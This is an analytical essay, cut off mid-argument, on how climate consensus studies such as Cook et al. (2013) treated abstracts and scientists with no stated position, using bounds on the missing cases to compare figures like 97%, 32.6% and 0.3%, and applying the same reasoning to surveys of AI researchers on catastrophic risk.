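# How climate consensus studies treated papers and scientists with no stated position, and what that implies for counts of AI researchers on catastrophic risk

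## The choice of denominator in a count of experts

To measure how widely experts accept a claim, researchers usually classify papers by their position on it or survey the people who write them. Both methods produce a percentage, which depends on whether the denominator includes papers and people with no stated position. This choice matters because most abstracts of climate papers contain no statement about the cause of global warming, and most artificial intelligence (AI) researchers who receive a survey about AI's risks never reply.

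In the best-known count, *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (2013), Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues sorted 11,944 abstracts by position on human-caused warming. The abstracts dated from 1991 to 2011 and matched a search for "global warming" or "global climate change".

| Position in the abstract | Abstracts | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses human-caused warming | 3,896 | 32.6% |
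| Rejects it | 78 | 0.7% |
| States that the cause is uncertain | 40 | 0.3% |
| No position | 7,930 | 66.4% |

Cook and colleagues found 3,896 abstracts that endorsed human-caused warming, which is 32.6% of the 11,944 in their study. Excluding the 7,930 abstracts that stated no position leaves 4,014, and the same 3,896 endorsements are 97.1% of those. Since 78 abstracts rejected human-caused warming, the other 11,866, or 99.3% of the total, did not reject it. All three percentages are arithmetically correct. Cook and colleagues reported both the 32.6% and the 97.1% in the summary of their paper, but only the 97.1% became famous.

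The numerator is also open to choice, and disputes over the 97% often mix the two choices. The 3,896 endorsements vary in strength. A 2014 post on the economics site Econlib broke them down: 64 abstracts put the human share of warming above half, 922 endorsed human-caused warming explicitly without quantifying it, and 2,910 endorsed it by implication. The post divided the 64 by all 11,944 abstracts to get 0.5%, then conceded that this denominator includes abstracts with no position. Dividing by the 4,014 instead raises the figure only to 1.6%. Nearly all of the gap between 0.5% and 97% therefore comes from combining a stricter claim in the numerator with a larger group in the denominator, and a reader who sees only the final percentages cannot tell how much each contributed.

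### Three treatments of the silent

Here, *silent* describes a paper or person in the group under study with no recorded position on the claim. A researcher can leave silent papers or people out of the denominator, count them as agreeing, or keep them in the denominator without counting them as agreeing.

Setting aside the abstracts with no stated position gives Cook and colleagues' 97.1%. As a description of the 4,014 abstracts that address the cause of warming, this figure requires no assumption about the others. But anyone who says that 97% of climate papers, or of climate scientists, agree is assuming that the silent would divide as the rest do, so that whether an author mentions the cause of warming in an abstract is unrelated to what he or she believes about it. The same assumption underlies ordinary election polls. Dominitz and Manski (2024) point out in *Using Total Margin of Error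 to Account for Non-Sampling Error* that the usual practice of reporting only the preferences of those who answered is unbiased only if non-response is random.

Counting the 7,930 abstracts with no stated position as agreement, along with the 3,896 that endorse the claim, gives 99.0%. Adding the 40 uncertain abstracts gives 99.3%. A researcher who counts this way either assumes that every silent author accepts the claim or redefines consensus as the absence of objection. The redefinition is legitimate if the researcher states it, but finding that 99% do not object is weaker than finding that 99% agree.

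If abstracts with no stated position stay in the denominator, the share endorsing the claim is 32.6%. This figure is also accurate as a count of abstracts that express an endorsement. As a measure of opinion, it is right only if none of the authors who stated no position agree with the claim, which is very hard to believe. It can also lead readers to mistake the remaining 67.4% for dissenters, when only 0.7% of the abstracts reject the claim.

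*Ninety-Nine Percent?* (2023), a critique by Israeli scientists, applies all three treatments to a later literature count by Lynas and colleagues. Of the 2,718 climate-related abstracts in that count, 892 endorsed human-caused warming and four rejected it. The critique calculates support at about 99.5% when abstracts with no position are excluded, 99.85% when everything short of rejection counts as support, and about 32% when the endorsements are divided by all the abstracts. The results resemble those from Cook and colleagues' data because the share of abstracts with no position is almost identical, at 67% against 66%. The critics also deliberately make the error just mentioned, to show that counting all non-endorsers as opponents would mean 67% of the literature rejects human-caused warming, a result they call unrealistic.

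### The formula and the bounds

One line of algebra covers all of these cases. Let *s* be the silent share of the group, *a* the share who agree among the rest, and *q* the share who agree among the silent. The agreement in the whole group is then

agreement = (1 − *s*)*a* + *sq*

For Cook and colleagues' abstracts, *s* is 0.664 and *a* is 0.971, so agreement is 0.326 + 0.664*q*. Only *q* is unknown, and each of the three treatments amounts to a guess at it. Excluding abstracts with no stated position sets *q* equal to *a*, counting them as agreement sets it to 1, and keeping them in the denominator as not agreeing sets it to 0.

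A researcher who declines to guess *q* can still calculate the lowest and highest possible agreement, called the *bounds*. Since *q* is a share, it must lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives the lower bound, (1 − *s*)*a*, and setting it to 1 gives the upper bound, (1 − *s*)*a* + *s*. For the abstracts that Cook and colleagues read, the bounds are 32.6% and 99.0%. The distance between them, 66.4 percentage points, is exactly the silent share, so a larger sample with the same proportions would not reduce it.

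The systematic study of such bounds is largely the work of the economist Charles Manski, who calls the approach partial identification. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, Manski (2003) starts from what the data show with no assumption about the missing cases, then examines how far each added assumption narrows the range. Stronger assumptions make the inference less credible, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. He also shows that an assumption about the missing cases alone is non-refutable, so no pattern among the 4,014 abstracts with a position could contradict a claim about the 7,930 without one. Horowitz and Manski (1995) reached the same conclusion for surveys. Except in special cases, a single figure for the whole population rests on assumptions about nonrespondents that cannot be tested with the data in hand. For the abstracts without a position,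 a researcher can still learn something about *q* by reading the full papers or writing to their authors.

The formula also shows how much error comes from leaving out the silent. *a* minus the true agreement equals *s*(*a* − *q*), the silent share multiplied by the difference in agreement between the two groups. The error is zero if the silent agree at the same rate as everyone else, and small if hardly anyone is silent. In the climate case, 97.1% would be 2 points too low if all the silent abstracts came from authors who accept human-caused warming, and 64 points too high if none did.

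Half of all 11,944 abstracts is 5,972, which is 2,076 more than the number of endorsements Cook and colleagues found. Endorsements would reach half if 26% of the 7,930 abstracts that stated no position were added to them. Anyone who believes that at least about a quarter of the papers with no stated position accept human-caused warming can therefore say that a majority of all the papers do, without assuming that these papers resemble the rest. A claim of 90% agreement would require 86% of the papers with no stated position to endorse.

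An old complaint about bounds of this kind is that they are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran worked them out for survey non-response in 1953 and gave them up for that reason. Election polls show the problem. Dominitz and Manski discuss a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024 in which pollsters called more than 113,000 people and 1,532 answered. If nothing is assumed about the people who didn't answer, the bounds on Donald Trump's share of the two-candidate vote run from under 1% to over 99%.

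One reply is that a researcher rarely knows nothing about the silent, and partial knowledge narrows the range. If there were good reason to think that at least half of the silent climate papers accept human-caused warming, the lower bound would rise from 32.6% to 65.8%. The other reply concerns honesty about where a figure comes from. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that conclusions from weak assumptions can win wide agreement, while those that need strong assumptions tend to provoke dispute. He calls contradictory predictions that come from different assumptions "dueling certitudes". He is writing about policy forecasts, but the dispute between "97%" and "a third" has the same form. Both sides have the same data, and each is certain of a figure that depends on a value of *q* it has not stated.

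Dominitz and Manski suggest the midpoint of the bounds for a pollster who wants a single number and knows nothing about the non-respondents, because it minimizes the largest possible error. For Cook and colleagues' abstracts, the midpoint is 66%, which can be wrong by at most 33 points. It would be odd to report this as the level of agreement among climate papers, because the midpoint is meant for people with no information about the non-respondents, and we have some information about the climate papers that state no position. *Ninety-Nine Percent?* treats its own lower bound similarly, granting that the neutral papers are quite unlikely all to oppose the consensus.

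### Kinds of silence

Which value of *q* is reasonable depends on why the silent are silent, and the reasons differ a good deal.

Many papers state no position because they are about something else. Cook and colleagues' examples of climate research include a paper on automating the measurement of polar ice thickness from radar data, whose authors had no reason to discuss what causes warming. For such papers, it is unclear what *q* measures. It might be the share of full texts that endorse the claim somewhere after the abstract, or the share of authors who would endorse it if asked, and these need not be equal. *Ninety-Nine Percent?* makes the related point that one cannot safely infer the opinions of all a paper's authors from its position.

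Some people have no stated position because nobody asked them, which is sometimes harmless. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) identified 165,226 people who had written AI-related papers and invited 99,516 of them at random. Chance alone excluded the other 65,710, so there is no reason to expect them to differ from those invited. Random selection is the only case in which a study's design justifies setting aside people with no stated position. It does not justify setting aside people who were never on the list, such as researchers at companies that have stopped publishing.

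Other people receive the invitation but do not take the survey, which survey researchers call *unit non-response*. Some never open the message, and others refuse for reasons connected with the subject. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among about 20,000 researchers whom the organisation AI Impacts invited to one of its surveys. He read the questions, found that many of them took the perspective of people who fear extinction from AI, and declined. His refusal proves nothing about the other non-respondents, but it shows that a person's view on the claim can cause the silence, and in that case *q* will differ from *a*. In a letter from before 2014, which Bostrom and Müller (2025) reprint in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, they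 told prominent AI researchers that the results would reflect the field's actual views only if nearly everybody answered.

People who return a questionnaire may still not state a position on every question. Skipping a question is called *item non-response*. In the survey analysed by O'Donovan and colleagues, 542 of 4,260 respondents skipped the question about what most worried them. Ticking "don't know" is an *undetermined answer*, which is harder to classify because it may express a considered judgement that the evidence does not settle the matter. In the poll that Dominitz and Manski discuss, 49% chose Trump, 41% chose Joe Biden and 10% said they did not know or refused to say. The conventional calculation drops the last group and gives Trump 54%. But a truly undecided voter does not support him, so if the aim is to measure how many voters do, the figure among respondents is 49%.

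The 40 uncertain climate abstracts raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Cook and colleagues treated a statement that the cause of warming is unresolved as a position, and included those abstracts in the denominator. Excluding them would raise the consensus figure from 97.1% to 98.0%. The number 40 is an estimate from a second reading of 1,000 abstracts in the no-position group, and corresponds to about five uncertain abstracts in that sample.

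Finally, some people have not thought about the question, so even a better survey would not find an opinion they already hold. If pressed, they may well give an answer, but they will have formed it on the spot. Whether they belong in the denominator depends on what the percentage is for. Someone who wants to know what informed people conclude has reason to leave them out. But someone who claims that a view is widespread in a profession has to count them, because a view is not widespread if most members have never considered it.

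### Why the choice arises for AI researchers

Most AI researchers have never publicly stated a view on whether AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, so anyone who describes the field's opinion must decide whether and how to count them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) asserts a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe is a significant threat. It cites people who signed a public statement and people who answered a survey, and leaves out everyone who did neither. Karanam, a member of the team behind the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, reaches the opposite conclusion in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, whose title continues "Our survey suggests not". In that survey, 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. On that reading, everyone who named a different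 worry counts as unconcerned.

The bounds are also wide for AI researchers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, which went to 19,874 addresses. Of the 1,489 researchers who answered some version of its question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, 51% gave such an outcome a chance of at least 10%. Without any assumption about the others, the share among all those invited is between 4% and 96%. This range is approximate because some invitations went to people who should not have received one.

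## Cook et al. 2013: papers with no position set aside

Cook and colleagues set out to extend a count that the historian of science Naomi Oreskes published in an essay in *Science* in December 2004. Oreskes and her research assistants read 928 abstracts, published in refereed journals from 1993 to 2003, that matched the phrase "global climate change". The essay originally gave the phrase as "climate change", which the journal corrected in *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005). The error matters to anyone repeating the count, because the shorter phrase returns far more papers.

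Oreskes sorted the abstracts largely by subject. About 20% endorsed the consensus explicitly, 5% proposed ways to limit climate change, and roughly half dealt with its impacts. She counted all three groups, 75% of the abstracts, as accepting the consensus explicitly or implicitly. The other 25% dealt with research methods or past climates and took no position on present warming. No abstract rejected the consensus. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, a 2007 book chapter about the same abstracts, Oreskes states the consensus in a weak form, that the global climate is changing and human activity is at least part of the reason.

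Oreskes kept the quarter of abstracts that took no position in the denominator, so her 75% is a share of all 928. She acknowledged that some of the authors might privately think current climate change is natural, and in the chapter she calls the papers on methods and past climates "essentially neutral". Even so, she concluded that publishing scientists agree with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. She based that conclusion heavily on the fact that none of the abstracts rejected the consensus position.

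Oreskes assumed that papers on impacts accept that people cause warming, even if they don't say so, and about two thirds of the endorsements in her 75% come from that assumption. But someone can study how warming affects a fishery without mentioning, or even believing, that people cause it. Cook and colleagues instead looked for wording in each abstract that implied a position.

### How the raters classified the abstracts

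In March 2012, volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that Cook founded, searched the Web of Science database for articles from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change". They found 12,465 papers and removed 521: 186 that were not peer-reviewed, 288 that were not about climate and 47 that had no abstract. Raters then read the title and abstract of each remaining paper, without seeing its authors, journal or date, and gave it one of seven levels. The counts below come from *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2014), a response to a critic.

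| Level | Meaning | Example, paraphrased | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explicit endorsement, humans the main cause | Rising greenhouse gas concentrations caused most twentieth-century warming | 64 |
| 2 | Explicit endorsement, no amount given | Greenhouse gas emissions contribute to global climate change | 922 |
| 3 | Implicit endorsement | Storing carbon in soil is important for limiting climate change | 2,910 |
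| 4 | No position, or cause uncertain | The abstract does not mention the cause, or calls the extent of human-induced warming inconclusive | 7,970 |
| 5 | Implicit rejection | Natural causes could plausibly explain a major part or all of twentieth-century warming | 54 |
| 6 | Explicit rejection, no amount given | The temperature record gives little support to a catastrophic view of the greenhouse effect | 15 |
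| 7 | Explicit rejection, humans causing less than half | The human contribution to carbon dioxide and warming is negligible | 9 |

Levels 1 to 3 counted as endorsement. The 97.1% therefore measures agreement that humans are causing global warming, and only level 1 requires them to be the main cause. Three quarters of the endorsements are at level 3, so the number of papers with no position depends a good deal on how the raters separated level 3 from level 4.

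Cook and colleagues had 894 abstracts matching the phrase and years Oreskes used, nearly as many as her 928. Like her, they found no rejections. But they classified only 28% as endorsing human-caused warming and 72% as taking no position, while she had 75% and 25%. The two studies covered much the same literature, and most of the 47-percentage-point gap comes from her assumption about papers on impacts.

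Even when abstracts with no position are set aside, the result still depends on how raters classify abstracts. Cook and colleagues compared their results with Schulte's analysis of 539 abstracts from January 2004 to mid-February 2007. He found that 45% endorsed the consensus and 6% rejected it, or 88% endorsement among those with a position. For a similar period and the same search phrase, Cook and colleagues found 97%. Schulte also counted six explicit rejections, while they counted none. They suggested that he found higher shares of both endorsements and rejections because their own strict method left more abstracts with no position. Authors later rated 58 of their own papers from this period, and only one was a rejection.

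Two people rated each abstract, and they initially chose different levels for 33% of them. Each could then see the other's rating, without knowing whose it was, and defend or change their own. This cut the disagreements to 16%, and a third person settled those. In their reply, Cook and colleagues report that this process removed 281 abstracts from the endorsing group and 32 from the rejecting group. It therefore added about 300 abstracts to the group with no stated position. It also raised the consensus figure from 96.6% to 97.1%, because the rejecting group shrank by a larger proportion.

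The economist Richard Tol objected, in *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016), that Cook et al. (2013) did not explain how they kept their raters independent of one another. Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014) had already answered a similar complaint in *24 Critical Errors in Tol (2014)*. They wrote that raters discussed a few example abstracts during training but otherwise worked independently, and that the vast majority of disagreements were between endorsement and no position. This is a fair defence of the 97%, which hardly changes when an abstract moves between those two groups, but it is less reassuring about the 66.4%, which changes with every such move.

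In the last step, Cook and colleagues divided level 4. In an early summary of their results, they had reported all 7,970 abstracts at this level as having no position. For the published paper, they separated out an estimated 40 that were uncertain. That estimate is rough because it rests on only about five abstracts in the random sample of 1,000 that they re-read. Chance could easily have produced two or eleven instead, but this would have made little difference to the consensus figure, which would have been about 98% with two and 96% with eleven.

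### Reasons for setting the silent abstracts aside

Cook and colleagues expected most abstracts to state no position. They took the reason from Oreskes, who argued in a 2007 chapter that experts writing for other experts discuss what is still disputed and leave out what they all accept. Cook (2013), in *The Consensus Project self-rating data now available*, adds that an abstract is short and its author has no reason to use the space to state a settled fact. The project's FAQ, published by Skeptical Science, gives the example of geography papers, which do not need to state that the Earth is round.

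Their other argument is that the share of abstracts with no position rose by about 0.87 percentage points a year, or some 17 points between 1991 and 2011. One would expect this rise if scientists stop restating a conclusion as it becomes settled, and Skeptical Science presents the trend as confirmation of a prediction by Oreskes.

Silence could also have grown because more researchers in agriculture, medicine or engineering began to mention global warming in papers that have no bearing on its cause. The comparison with geography has a different weakness. We read silence about the shape of the Earth as agreement because we already know, from other evidence, that geographers think it is round. Consensus could likewise explain thousands of silent climate abstracts, but someone who doubts the consensus has no reason to accept that explanation.

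If authors omit the human cause because they take it for granted, their abstracts belong with the endorsements, and *q*, the share of the silent who agree, is close to 1. Cook and colleagues instead set these abstracts aside. That fits better with a reason they gave in 2014, when they called abstracts with no position irrelevant to the question of what causes warming. An irrelevant abstract is no evidence of agreement or disagreement. The 7,930 abstracts with no position probably include both irrelevant ones and ones that take the human cause for granted, and finding out how many there are of each required looking beyond the abstracts.

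### The authors' ratings of their own papers

Cook and colleagues did this by emailing authors and asking them to rate their own papers on the same seven levels, judging the whole paper, not just the abstract. They collected 8,547 email addresses, covering at least 60% of the papers from each year, and received 1,200 responses, a rate of 14%. After the same exclusions as before, they had self-ratings from 1,189 authors for 2,142 papers.

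The authors rated 1,342 papers as endorsing human-caused warming, 39 as rejecting it and 761 (35.5%) as taking no position. In the abstract ratings, the no-position share was 66.4%. Part of that difference comes from which authors replied, because the raters had put only 62.5% of these 2,142 abstracts at level 4. For the same papers, the no-position share was therefore 27 percentage points lower when authors rated the full text than when raters judged the abstract.

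Among the self-rated papers that took a position, 97.2% endorsed human-caused warming, almost the same as the 97.1% from the abstracts. The two calculations differ slightly, because the 97.1% counts uncertain abstracts among those with a position. The self-ratings have no separate group for uncertain papers, so any such papers are among the 761 excluded. When the uncertain abstracts are excluded too, the abstract figure rises to 98.0%, less than one point above the self-rated figure.

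Cook later released the individual ratings, leaving out six papers to protect their authors' anonymity. A reader cross-tabulated the ratings in the comments below Cook's post. This table groups the seven levels from that cross-tabulation.

| Raters' view of the abstract | Authors: endorses | Authors: no position | Authors: rejects | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses | 594 | 181 | 12 | 787 |
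| No position or uncertain | 722 | 597 | 20 | 1,339 |
| Rejects | 3 | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The middle row is the best evidence in the study about abstracts that state no position. Of the 1,339 papers in it, authors rated 722, or 54%, as endorsing human-caused warming, 597 as stating no position in the full text either, and 20 as rejecting it. Cook and colleagues give the endorsing share as 53.8% in the 2013 paper and 55% in their reply. Cook averaged the ratings when more than one author rated a paper, and differences in rounding those averages may explain the small mismatch.

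To use these ratings in the formula for total agreement, one has to decide what to do with the 597 papers that remain silent. If they stay in the denominator and do not count as agreeing, *q* is 0.538:

agreement = 0.326 + (0.664 × 0.538) = 0.683

By this estimate, about 68% of all the papers endorse human-caused warming somewhere in their text, more than double the 32.6% that do so in their abstracts. Among papers whose abstracts state no position, the share that endorse it in the full text is well above the 26% needed for a majority of all papers, but well below the 86% needed for 90% agreement.

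Setting aside the 597 leaves 742 papers in the middle row, of which 722, or 97.3%, endorse. Using 0.973 for *q* gives total agreement of 97.2%, which nearly matches the original figure. Leaving out the silent abstracts assumes that *q* equals *a*, and here they are nearly equal, at 97.3% and 97.1%. If authors who doubted the human cause had kept their doubts out of their abstracts, the full papers would have contained a much larger share of rejections.

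The self-ratings narrow the bounds even without any assumption about the 597 papers. If none of those papers' authors accept human-caused warming, *q* is 54%, and if all of them do, it is 98.5%. Total agreement then lies between 68% and 98%, compared with 33% to 99% from the abstracts alone. These narrower bounds assume that the self-rated papers are typical of the rest.

The 68% is probably somewhat too high as a count of full papers that endorse. It combines the authors' ratings of papers whose abstracts stated no position with the raters' ratings of abstracts that endorsed, and authors sometimes disagreed with the raters about the endorsing group. Of the 787 papers whose abstracts the raters had classed as endorsing, authors rated 181 (23%) as taking no position. Most of these, 144, were at level 3, where the raters had inferred an endorsement that the abstract did not state. In their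 reply, Cook and colleagues avoid this mixture by applying the authors' pattern of ratings to all 11,944 papers. They estimate that 7,603 take a position and that 96.7% of those endorse, so about 62% of all the papers endorse.

The self-ratings also bear on Oreskes's assumption about papers on impacts. Of the papers that matched her search phrase and years, 71 had a self-rating, and authors rated 69% of them as endorsing. With so few papers, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, but 69% is close to her 75% and far from the 28% that the raters found in the abstracts. Her crude rule came closer to the authors' view of their papers than a careful reading of the abstracts did. She welcomed the 2013 study as a "nice, independent confirmation", according to *Quantifying the consensus on climate*, a news item from the National Center for Science Education.

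In his 2014 re-analysis, *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*, Tol drew the opposite conclusion from the self-ratings. He treated them as a validation test of the abstract ratings and argued that the data failed it. By Cook's count, 50% of self-ratings showed stronger endorsement than the raters had found in the abstract, and 12% showed weaker endorsement. Cook and colleagues reply that the two sets of ratings should differ because the raters judged only the abstract, while the self-ratings describe the full paper.

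Both sides have a point. When an author rates a paper as an endorsement but the raters found no position in its abstract, the endorsement may appear later in the text, or the raters may have missed it in the abstract. We can't tell which from the ratings alone, so comparing them is a poor test of the raters' accuracy. This matters less for estimating *q*, because the author's judgement of the full paper is the better measure in either case. That judgement is still imperfect, since at least 3% of the self-rated papers had authors who disagreed with each other about the level of endorsement, by the count of the reader who made the table.

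### Authors who did not reply and papers that stayed silent

In the second phase, authors rated only 1,339 of the 7,970 papers whose abstracts were at level 4 (17%). For the other 6,631, either the team had no address for the authors or nobody replied. If we assume nothing about those papers, the only established endorsements are the 3,896 from the abstracts and the 722 from the middle row of the table, which together make up 38.7% of all the papers. The survey therefore raised the strict lower bound by only 6 percentage points, and any higher estimate depends on how closely the authors who replied resemble those who didn't.

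The raters had classified the abstracts of all the papers, so the papers with self-ratings can be compared with the full set. Among the papers with self-ratings, 36.9% of abstracts endorsed human-caused warming and 0.6% rejected it. Among all the papers, the figures were 32.6% and 0.7%. Authors whose abstracts endorsed human-caused warming were therefore slightly more likely to take part.

This check cannot detect whether, among authors with silent abstracts, those who replied differed from those who didn't. Someone who wrote about measuring ice thickness may have seen no point in answering a question about the cause of warming, while someone whose introduction discussed greenhouse gases had an obvious answer. If so, the true share of papers with silent abstracts that endorse is below 54%, and more than 35.5% of all the papers are silent throughout.

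A majority of papers would still endorse the consensus even if this kind of error were fairly large. Half of all 11,944 papers would endorse it if about 20% of the 6,631 unrated papers did, and 54% of the rated ones did. The 20% rises to about 35% if one also discounts the raters' endorsements at the rate that authors did.

The 97% is even more robust, because papers that take no position do not affect it. It would be much lower only if papers whose authors did not reply rejected the human cause much more often. Authors who replied rated 1.5% of the papers with silent abstracts as rejections. That rate would have to be between four and five times as high among papers whose authors did not reply for endorsement among those that take a position in the full text to fall from 97% to 90%, assuming that both groups endorse at the same rate. The abstracts give no sign of such a gap, since the two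 groups had similar rejection rates of 0.6% and 0.7%.

Even if every author had answered the survey, it would not have shown what authors think about human-caused warming when their papers never mention it. The survey told authors to rate what they had published, so an author who firmly accepts human-caused warming and one who doubts it would both have rated such a paper level 4. These papers also weaken the argument that authors leave out accepted facts to save space. An author might well do that in a 200-word abstract, but a paper that does not mention human-caused warming anywhere is more likely to be about something else. The change over time fits this reading. The share of abstracts with no position grew between 1991 and 2011, while the share of self-rated papers with no position shows no clear trend, although there were few self-rated papers from the early 1990s.

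Cook and colleagues also reported results by author, assigning each abstract's position to everyone who wrote it, 29,083 people in total. About 35% had written an abstract that endorsed human-caused warming, and 65% had written one that took no position. Among those whose abstracts took a position, the share with an endorsing abstract was 98.4%. In the second phase, respondents rated their own papers. By those ratings, 746 respondents had papers that endorsed human-caused warming, 28 had papers that rejected it and 415 had papers with no position. Without the last group, the endorsement rate is 96.4%.

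These are still classifications of papers rather than scientists, and the project did not always keep that distinction in public. Skeptical Science tells readers that people typically think around 50% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, and that the project "has shown that the reality is 97%". The self-ratings make it reasonable to extend the 97% from abstracts with a position to full papers with a position. Extending it to climate scientists in general requires a further assumption about the views of scientists whose papers never mention the cause of warming, which can be tested directly by asking them.

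## The objection that setting papers aside inflates the consensus

Critics of the 97% figure have proposed replacing it with a third, 0.3% or 91%. They get a third by putting abstracts that state no position back in the denominator. They get 0.3% by also counting as endorsements only the abstracts that attribute most of the warming to people. The 91% is an attempt to correct the raters' mistakes and, like the 97%, excludes abstracts that state no position. These arguments often appear together, but accepting one doesn't require accepting the others.

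### Putting the silent abstracts back

Cook and colleagues respond to the claim that only a third of the literature agrees in their list of errors in Tol's re-analysis. They say they made no claim about the whole literature, only about papers that state a position. A rebuttal page by one of the co-authors, Skeptical Science's *The Cook et al. (2013) 97% consensus result is robust*, adds that nobody can know the position behind an abstract that doesn't state one, so such abstracts must be excluded before estimating the consensus. It's true that nobody can know, but it doesn't follow that the abstracts must be excluded. The uncertainty is just as good a reason to report the bounds on the consensus, which are 33% and 99%.

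A better reply uses data from a critic, Tol, who cross-tabulated the abstracts by subject and level of endorsement in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*. The percentages in the last two columns below are calculated from his counts. The no-position column includes the 40 uncertain abstracts.

| Subject | Endorse | No position | Reject | No position, share of subject | Endorse, share of those with a position |
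|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impacts | 1,235 | 4,528 | 17 | 78% | 98.6% |
| Mitigation | 1,912 | 1,471 | 3 | 43% | 99.8% |
| Methods | 580 | 1,359 | 54 | 68% | 91.5% |
| Past climates | 169 | 612 | 4 | 78% | 97.7% |

How often abstracts state no position depends heavily on their subject. A paper on cutting emissions has a more obvious reason to mention what emissions do than a paper on how warming affects a species. Abstracts on impacts state no position more often than those on methods, but a smaller share of them reject the consensus (17 of 5,780, compared with 54 of 1,993). We might expect the opposite if abstracts that state no position usually concealed doubt. This comparison is between subjects, so it can't rule out that doubters within a subject are less likely than their colleagues to state a position.

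Setting papers aside changes the mix of subjects, and the same counts show how much this inflates the consensus. Mitigation papers make up 28% of all the abstracts but 48% of those that endorse or reject, and nearly all the mitigation abstracts that take a position endorse. Survey researchers correct this kind of imbalance by weighting each group by its true size. Weighted this way, overall agreement is 97.7%, assuming that abstracts with no position would divide as the others in their subject do. The unweighted figure is 98.0%, so the change in mix inflates the consensus by 0.3 percentage points. Both figures exclude the uncertain abstracts.

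The objection therefore counts against the sentence "97% of climate papers agree", but it doesn't show that the 97% is wrong for papers that state a position, or that only a third of authors agree. Hobbs, another critic, writes in a guest post on the climatologist Judith Curry's blog that abstracts are meant to report key findings, not to survey opinion. He is criticizing the 97%, but his point applies at least as strongly to the 33%.

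### Counting only quantified endorsements

The 0.3% figure comes from *Climate Consensus and 'Misinformation'* (Legates, Soon and colleagues, 2015), a contribution to a dispute about how to teach climate science. The paper takes the standard definition of the consensus to be that most warming since 1950 is human-caused, and reports that 0.3% of the abstracts endorse it. Christopher Monckton, a co-author, had first made the argument on a blog.

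The figure from Legates and colleagues can be rebuilt from the 64 abstracts that the raters put at level 1, the only level that requires an abstract to say humans are the main cause. Tol reports that Legates and colleagues judged 23 of these to be misplaced, which leaves 41.

| Change to the calculation | Abstracts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,896 of 4,014 | 97.1% |
| Put the silent abstracts in the denominator | 3,896 of 11,944 | 32.6% |
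| Count only level 1 as agreement | 64 of 11,944 | 0.5% |
| Remove the 23 disputed abstracts | 41 of 11,944 | 0.3% |

Adding the abstracts that take no position to the denominator divides the result by three, while the stricter claim divides it by 95. Most of the fall therefore comes from counting 3,832 abstracts as not agreeing because they endorse human-caused warming without saying that humans are the main cause. But an author who writes that emissions "contribute" to warming may well believe that they caused all of it.

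Only 73 abstracts, a very small share of the sample, directly address whether people caused most of the warming. Of these, 64 are at level 1, and the nine at level 7 say that humans caused less than half. If we assume only that any other abstract rejecting a human cause also rejects humans as the main cause, agreement could be anywhere from 0.3% to 99.3%. Legates and colleagues report the lower bound as though it were the level of support.

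By the same standard, only nine of the 11,944 abstracts, or 0.08%, count as rejections, as Skeptical Science points out. A reader who takes the 0.3% as evidence that scientists doubt the human role would have to take the 0.08% as evidence of the opposite.

Of the 73 abstracts that address the stricter claim, 64 (88%) endorse it. If we accept all 23 of Legates and colleagues' reclassifications and leave the nine rejections alone, the figure is 41 of 50, or 82%. Skeptical Science gives 65 of 75, or 87%, probably because the project's online database contains a few hundred abstracts that the published study left out. Of the 237 papers that their own authors rated at level 1 or 7, 228 (96%) put the human share above half. This figure, which is for full papers, is more useful than the 88%, because moving a single abstract from one side to the other changes the 88% by more than a point.

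Cook and colleagues accuse Legates and colleagues of demanding something that no literature could supply, a tactic they call "impossible expectation". But they do not show that the 23 reclassified abstracts belonged at level 1. Hobbs, a strict reader, accepted only one of the five level 1 abstracts published between 1991 and 1995, which is by Tol. One of the four he rejected concludes that greenhouse gases, not the sun, were the dominant contributor to warming since the nineteenth century, which seems to fit the raters' definition well enough. But another predicts future warming and does not state how much of the past warming people caused. The raters evidently made mistakes at level 1, but correcting them lowers the 88% only to 82%, which is still far above 0.3%.

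The critics have a stronger case about what the 97% means. Cook and colleagues write in the introduction to the 2013 paper that they set out to measure agreement that human activity is causing most of the current warming. In their reply to Tol, they again describe levels 1 to 3 as endorsing that claim, although levels 2 and 3 require only that humans are a cause. Hobbs uses a 2013 estimate by Otto and colleagues to explain why the difference matters. If greenhouse gases caused all the recent warming, doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by about 2.0°C. If they caused half of it, the figure would be about 1.0°C.

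Hobbs also found that abstracts at level 1 stayed between 1.2% and 1.9% of those taking a position in each part of the period from 1991 to 2011. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change said in 1990 that the warming was no larger than natural variability, and in 2007 that greenhouse gases had very likely caused most of it. The early percentages are based on only a handful of abstracts, but if authors used their abstracts to record how much warming they attributed to people, one would expect the percentage to rise. Hobbs concludes that raters cannot reliably find an author's views in an abstract, and if he is right, the 0.3% doesn't measure those views either.

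### Tol's figure of 91%

Tol left abstracts with no stated position out of his denominator. He argued instead that the raters had put many abstracts in the wrong category and that correcting these errors would reduce the consensus to 91%.

His calculation begins with the third of abstracts on which two raters initially disagreed. If errors are random, Tol says, each rater was wrong about 18.5% of the time. One can reproduce this number by supposing that a mistaken rater is equally likely to choose any of the six wrong levels. Two such raters would disagree on 33% of the abstracts and agree on the same wrong level for 0.6%. Tol then assumes that the raters made errors at the same rate when they settled their disagreements:

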